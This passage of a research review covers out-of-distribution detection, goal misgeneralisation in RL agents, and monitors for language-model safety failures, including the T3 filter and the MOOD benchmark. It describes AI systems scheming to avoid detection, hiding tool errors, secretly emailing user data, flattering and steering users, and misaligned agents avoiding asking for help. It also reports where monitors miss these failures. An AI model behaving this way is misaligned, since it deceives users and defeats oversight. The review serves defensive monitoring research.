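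Later work reduced some of the drawbacks. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) counts each abstention as a fixed loss. The learner's total loss is almost as low as if it had known which inputs the attacker replaced and abstained on exactly those. For V = 10 and 10,000 inputs, the excess is at most about 3% of the batch. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a polynomial-time method that requires only a learner for data with one-sided noise. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) provides the first complete algorithms that remain efficient in high dimensions, but for simple classes such as halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary and are much simpler than deep networks.

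### An agent that pursues the wrong goal

A reinforcement learning agent takes a series of actions and learns which ones earn reward. It can act competently in a new situation and still pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. Pursuing either goal, "reach the coin" or "reach the end", had earned the same reward in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

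An image with the coin in the middle of the level is outside the training support, so an exact region would exclude it. But the image differs from training images in only a few pixels, while every new level differs in far more. A practical detector tolerant enough to accept new levels could easily accept the moved coin too.

An agent can also keep pursuing the wrong goal on inputs within the support. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a small area near the top right corner, the agent still tended to head for the corner, although this no longer always led to the cheese.

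#### Asking for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors could identify when a CoinRun agent should ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of each level and an expert with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a detector flagged a moment, the expert chose the next action.

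Five of the detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as a low probability for its most likely action. Two others used Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from that point. One used the raw image and the other used the agent's own features.

All the detectors improved on the agent playing alone. But the uncertainty scores did worse than asking for help at random with a fixed probability at each step, and Deep-SVDD did only about as well as this random baseline. With the uncertainty scores, the agent usually asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

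The researchers then trained two controllers directly on the test levels to see how much improvement was possible. Both did far better than the detectors. The one given the raw image triggered a help request 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's features triggered a request 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all, in which case no detector using them could detect that the coin had moved.

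Plaut reports a follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The two best methods were using the top probability and asking at random at each step. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to hand over control. The top probability did much better than in the earlier study, so the ranking of methods may depend on how the expert intervenes.

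The heuristic works because agents that take longer get more help. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, an agent that gets the coin in 20 steps has an 18% chance of asking for help by then, while one still wandering after 100 steps has a 63% chance. Plaut points out that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If touching the wall killed the agent, help would often arrive too late.

The difficulty also arises outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, where each method decides when to hand over control. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policies.

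#### Changing the training

It may be easier to prevent the wrong goal than to detect it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in both cases the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) depends less on such knowledge because it favours training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. These tend to include levels on which the intended goal and its substitute call for different behaviour, provided that the level generator can produce them.

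Another approach is to predict which goal an agent will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered them pairs of objects in new combinations. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. With a single score per object for each agent, Brown and Young could predict which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from an early stage of training persisted after the agent had learned a new goal. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this is not a general rule. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find yellow lines and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

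### What other checks can add

An estimate of the region is still useful alongside other checks. It can be used to reject an input like the aeroplane before anyone acts on the network's answer, whereas the other checks often find a problem only after it has caused errors. The table gives a rough judgement of which failures each check can reveal or prevent.

| Check | New proportions | Changed answers | Errors on accepted inputs | Adversary | Wrong goal |
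|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing batches of inputs | Yes | No | No | Partly | Sometimes |
| Checking a random sample of outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if attacks are common | After the fact |
| Rejecting low-confidence answers | Partly | No | Partly | No | Sometimes |
| Varying the training and test conditions | Partly | No | Partly | No | If the right thing varies |

Checking a random sample covers the widest range of failures, but it misses rare attacks. It also gives little protection when an agent's first mistake is irreversible. Such an agent has to ask for help before it acts, but Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking. He therefore proposes asking for help as part of training, not as a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment.

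## Language models and open-ended text inputs

People can type anything into a language model, which receives the text as a sequence of tokens of any length. Tokens can't change slightly, as pixel values can. Adding the word "not" reverses an instruction, while a complete paraphrase keeps its meaning, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much two texts differ in meaning. Detectors for text therefore rely on a language model's probabilities or activations.

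### Choosing a reference for text

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines a text as out-of-distribution if the reference distribution gives it a probability below a threshold ε. Taken literally, this rule would flag almost every long text, so a usable score has to correct for length. If each token has a probability of 0.25 given the tokens before it, 10 tokens have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁶, and 100 tokens about 10⁻⁶⁰.

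Choosing the reference also takes more thought for text than for photographs. A language model's pretraining data covers much of what people write, including insults and insecure code, so few inputs are unlike anything in it. Engineers therefore choose a narrower reference, such as the news articles used to train a summariser, the requests that a service is meant to answer, or the conversations used to train a safety classifier. A cooking recipe is out of distribution for the news summariser but not for a general assistant.

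Even a small departure from a narrow reference can cause errors. Hofmann and colleagues describe how a summariser trained on BBC articles commonly responds to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

### Perplexity, activations and ensembles

Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the n tokens of a text:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

If the model assigns every token a probability of 0.25, the text's perplexity is 4, whatever its length. A high perplexity means that the text was hard for the model to predict. To measure how unfamiliar a text is relative to a chosen set of reference texts, engineers can first fine-tune the model on that set.

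Perplexity averages log-probabilities over all tokens, so it can hide a few strange ones. Suppose 95 tokens in a text have a probability of 0.25 and five have a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is 5.3, compared with 4 if all 100 tokens had a probability of 0.25. A text in a slightly unusual style, with a probability of 0.15 for every token, has a higher perplexity of 6.7.

The Mahalanobis score works on text much as it does on images. A common version averages a text's activation vectors and scores the result against one Gaussian fitted to the whole reference. Averaging can hide anomalies. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, each familiar text has one token with activations near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0).

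Their method, AP-OOD, uses several weighted averages instead. For a learned direction w, a token with activations z gets a weight proportional to exp(β·⟨w, z⟩). With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the first token of the familiar text gets 98% of the weight, and the weighted average of ⟨w, z⟩ is 1.93. The weighted average is 0 for the unfamiliar text, so the two texts are now easy to tell apart. Setting β = 0 makes the weights equal and, with enough directions, gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

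Hofmann and colleagues compared the three scores on a summariser trained on BBC articles. They computed perplexity on the summaries and the other two on the input texts. The figures are AUROC values.

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail articles | 0.417 | 0.690 | 0.975 |
| Newsroom articles | 0.529 | 0.864 | 0.985 |
| Reddit posts | 0.826 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
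| SAMSum dialogues | 0.779 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

News from another publisher was the hardest case to detect with either perplexity or the Mahalanobis score. The model's summaries of CNN articles were, if anything, slightly more predictable than its summaries of BBC articles.

Ensembles have been less useful so far. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained five safety classifiers and used the highest of their scores, which should be high if the classifiers disagree about an unfamiliar conversation. This did slightly worse than a single classifier because their outputs were highly correlated.

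Any of these scores can also end up measuring text length. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested a score based on how activations vary and drift between layers. The score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530.

### Trust the Typical

The most ambitious use of support estimation on text is a safety filter that learns only from harmless prompts. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that attacks on language models have to depart from ordinary language, so a filter can catch them without having seen any. Their method, T3, adapts the image detector Forte:

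1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts, mostly instructions and questions that people have written for AI assistants.
2. Turn each prompt into three vectors with three encoders, which are networks that give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Scale every vector to length 1.
3. In each of the three spaces, compute Forte's four statistics for every new prompt. Precision and density depend on the balls around the reference prompts, which form the estimated region. Recall is the share of reference prompts inside a ball around the new prompt, which reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts, and coverage records whether there are any.
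4. Fit a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts, and flag new prompts whose numbers are unusual.

If the new prompts come from the same distribution as the reference, the average recall is k/n, whatever the distribution or the dimension. If we rank one reference prompt and the other n − 1 new prompts by their distance from a new prompt y, the reference prompt is equally likely to take any of the n places. It lies inside the ball around y if it takes one of the first k.

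Coverage can also reveal a change that stays within the support. For large samples, its average is

1 − E[exp(−λ·k·r(y))],

where λ is the number of reference prompts per new prompt, and r(y) is the reference density at y divided by the density of the new prompts there. With λ = 1 and k = 5, coverage is 0.993 if nothing has changed. If half of the new prompts come from places where r is 0.2 and half from places where it is 1.8, coverage drops to 0.816. It would drop by the same amount if harmless users had simply moved on to other topics.

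#### Results

On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 2.0% for T3 with the one-class support vector machine, against 75.2% for DuoGuard, a safety classifier they call the best baseline. In their own results, PolyGuard (53.2%) and Google's Perspective API (51.7%) did better than DuoGuard, though still far worse than T3.

They define FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, which is the opposite of the definition in most of the papers on images. Some of their figures don't fit this definition. One test used 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, and its FPR@95 of 4.35% equals 2/46 but doesn't match any whole number of safe prompts. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, T3's figures of 22.17% and 25.17% equal 133/600 and 151/600, and again no whole number of safe prompts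 gives either. These figures look like shares of harmful prompts accepted at a threshold that passes 95% of safe ones. The OffensEval result would be excellent under either definition. If it was calculated the same way as these figures, T3 missed 2% of the offensive posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts. Under the printed definition, it missed 5% while flagging 2%.

T3 did much worse on some other collections. The table gives FPR@95 for the same version of T3 and for the best other detector on each collection.

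| Harmful texts | T3 | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench, direct harmful requests | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails, harmful questions | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest, prompts that test over-refusal | 87.6% | 73.8% |

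As with Forte, the best results depend on receiving inputs in batches, and a benchmark supplies hundreds of harmful prompts from one source. When Ganguly and colleagues used only precision and density, which don't depend on the other new prompts, FPR@95 rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks. A single attack among thousands of ordinary requests may therefore be much harder to detect than the main results suggest.

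The choice of encoder also matters. T3's FPR@95 on OffensEval was 41% with a larger encoder of 4 billion parameters and 40% with one of 8 billion.

T3 is fast enough to run while a model generates text. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and checked the text about every 20 words in batches of 32. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The experiment measured only speed, so it doesn't show how well T3 detects harmful text in such small, mixed batches.

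### Whether harmful text is atypical

T3's reference consists mainly of instructions to an assistant, while OffensEval consists of social media posts. A detector could separate the two by style without recognising anything offensive. A fairer test of the premise would compare harmful posts with harmless posts from the same source.

Saghir ran this kind of test with a different detector, which summarises each text by nine features of how activations change from layer to layer in a small language model, then measures its Mahalanobis distance from harmless texts. After matching for length, the AUROC was 0.444 for hateful tweets against other tweets and 0.467 for toxic comments against non-toxic ones from Civil Comments. Harmful texts therefore tended to score as slightly less unusual than harmless ones. T3's AUROC on toxic comments from Civil Comments was 0.968, but that was against its usual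 safe prompts. The detectors also differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the choice of comparison texts.

The reversal has a simple geometric explanation. For any group of texts,

average squared distance from the reference centre = squared distance between the two centres + spread around the group's own centre.

Suppose harmless tweets are centred on the reference with a spread of 9, and hateful tweets are centred 1 away with a spread of 5. The averages are 9 and 6, so the hateful tweets are closer on average even though their centre is farther away. Hateful tweets may resemble one another more than harmless tweets do, since harmless tweets can be about anything. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 on the hateful tweets, so the features still contained useful information.

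The reversal does not always occur. On the development data, the same distance separated jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.850 after length matching, and the AUROC for spam was 0.848.

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a similar problem with a simpler rule, which scores a response by its cosine similarity to the average safe response. Two of the datasets have human-labeled safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, which removes differences in topic. On these, the rule's AUROC ranged from 0.457 to 0.545 across four encoders. Adding an average unsafe response and scoring along the line between the two averages raised the range to 0.588 to 0.738. The finding doesn't extend to methods that estimate a whole region, such as T3.

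The same study shows how much the choice of prompts can inflate test scores. A classifier that saw only the prompts achieved an AUROC of about 0.7 when predicting whether responses in the full BeaverTails dataset were safe. On the matched data, its AUROC dropped to between 0.522 and 0.548.

Ganguly and colleagues also looked for cases where their premise fails. In HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two responses, they treated the chosen responses as familiar and the rejected ones as unfamiliar. No detector did much better than guessing. They point out that the chosen responses also contain a lot of profanity, and conclude that the reference data has to be clean. The profanity is probably part of the reason, but the two responses in a pair also often differ by only a few words, which cleaning the reference data would not change.

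T3 did better on a test of 46 attacks disguised as students' questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. A polite, educational tone therefore does not always make an attack look typical. However, the attacks all came from one method, so they may share phrasing that sets them apart from ordinary questions.

These tests suggest that harmful text is often atypical, though a question with a harmful purpose can sound ordinary. Harmless requests can also be extremely unusual.

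### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues supplement a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations, with a measure of how unfamiliar a conversation is. The guard model may wrongly classify a conversation as safe if its training data didn't include that kind of failure. An OOD detector could still flag the conversation as unlike the training data.

This is difficult to test with existing guard models, because companies train them on huge collections of known failures and rarely say exactly what those contain. Any new failure that researchers discovered would also soon enter the training data of the next models. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations and held back several known kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), contains seven:

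- Jailbreaks, such as a harmful request written in code.
- Pretended tool use, in which the assistant hides an error or uses a tool that doesn't exist. In one example, an attempt to create a playlist fails and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- Hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing a user's data to someone else.
- Insecure code, which the assistant supplies without a warning.
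- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy, or flattery at the expense of the truth.
- Controlling behaviour, in which the assistant steers the user towards harmful actions.

In the last three, the prompts resemble the training prompts and only the responses are unusual. To check that the failures were absent from the training data, the researchers used a language model to search a sample for them. It usually flagged at most a few per cent of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

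They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations from the familiar distribution, which is about 22 conversations. They then measured recall, the share of each kind of failure that the monitor flagged. To combine a guard model with an OOD detector, they added the scores,

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ·S_OOD(x),

and chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. This avoids tuning the monitor on the failures it is supposed to discover.

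The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters. The Mahalanobis score uses the guard model's activations at the last token, which worked better than averaging over all tokens.

| Failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Pretended tool use | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
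| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as an increase in average recall from 39% to 45%. Their average also includes familiar unsafe conversations, and every monitor in the table catches about 91% of those. Over the seven unfamiliar failures alone, recall rises from 31% to 39%, which is a slightly larger improvement, but the monitor still misses most of these failures.

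Perplexity helps detect sycophancy because flattery makes many tokens in a response surprising. It doesn't help detect tool deception, where only a few words are false in a long and otherwise normal conversation. The Mahalanobis score can also miss a failure if the guard model's activations don't represent what is unusual about it, just as a classifier of cats and trucks may not represent what distinguishes dogs.

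#### Larger models and more training data

Adding detectors improved the smallest model more than enlarging it did. A guard model based on Qwen2.5, another open model, had an average recall of 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters and 36.0% with 32 billion. The smaller model reached 36.7% when combined with both detectors. These averages again include familiar failures, but the ranking is the same without them. The perplexity detector is a second model of the same size, so the combination takes more compute than the small guard model alone, but far less than the large one.

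The benefit may not continue in larger models. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, adding both detectors raised average recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model with unsuitable settings.

Training on related failures can help much more than using either detector. Adding examples of hidden tool use to the 9-billion-parameter guard model's training data raised its recall on pretended tool use from 0.6% to 28.4%. More varied training data helps with some new failures but not others. Training on all six other failures raised recall on scheming from 37.1% to 81.6%, but recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%.

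#### False alarms on harmless Swahili

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis score instead raised it to 98.4%. The monitor with the Mahalanobis score caught only 1.8% of the insecure code, so how unusual a conversation was by this score had little to do with how harmful it was.

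Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data reduced false alarms to 7.6% without changing recall on the failures. This is encouraging for new kinds of input that engineers have already noticed and checked. A service with users around the world would still receive many others, each of which could cause a burst of false alarms before anyone updated the detector. The experiment also doesn't show whether the updated detector would catch harmful conversations in Swahili.

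### Why the two sets of results differ

T3 misses only a few per cent of the harmful texts in its best tests, while the best monitor on MOOD misses more than half of the unfamiliar failures. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the detectors had to separate. T3's easiest tests compare ordinary instructions with text from another source, so any difference between the sources can help the detector. In three of the MOOD sets, the familiar and unfamiliar conversations have similar prompts, so the detector has to rely on something unusual in the response. The two cases resemble far and near OOD images, respectively.

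The thresholds also differ, since MOOD allows false alarms on only 1% of familiar safe conversations, whereas FPR@95 allows a 5% error rate in one of the two classes. The guard model's average recall on MOOD rose from 38.8% to 44.1% when Feng and colleagues allowed 2% false alarms instead of 1%, so the threshold matters but probably doesn't explain most of the gap. T3 also benefits from using a whole batch of prompts, while the MOOD monitors score each conversation separately.

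The Swahili result also raises the question of whether T3 flags harmless prompts in languages other than English. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 detects toxic prompts in 14 languages with an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982. It does as well in English as in the other 13, so it is not merely detecting foreign languages. But they didn't test harmless prompts in those 13, so their results don't rule this out.

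No one seems to have independently replicated either study as of early December 2026. A direct comparison would involve running T3 on the MOOD conversations one at a time, with the same restricted reference and 1% threshold.
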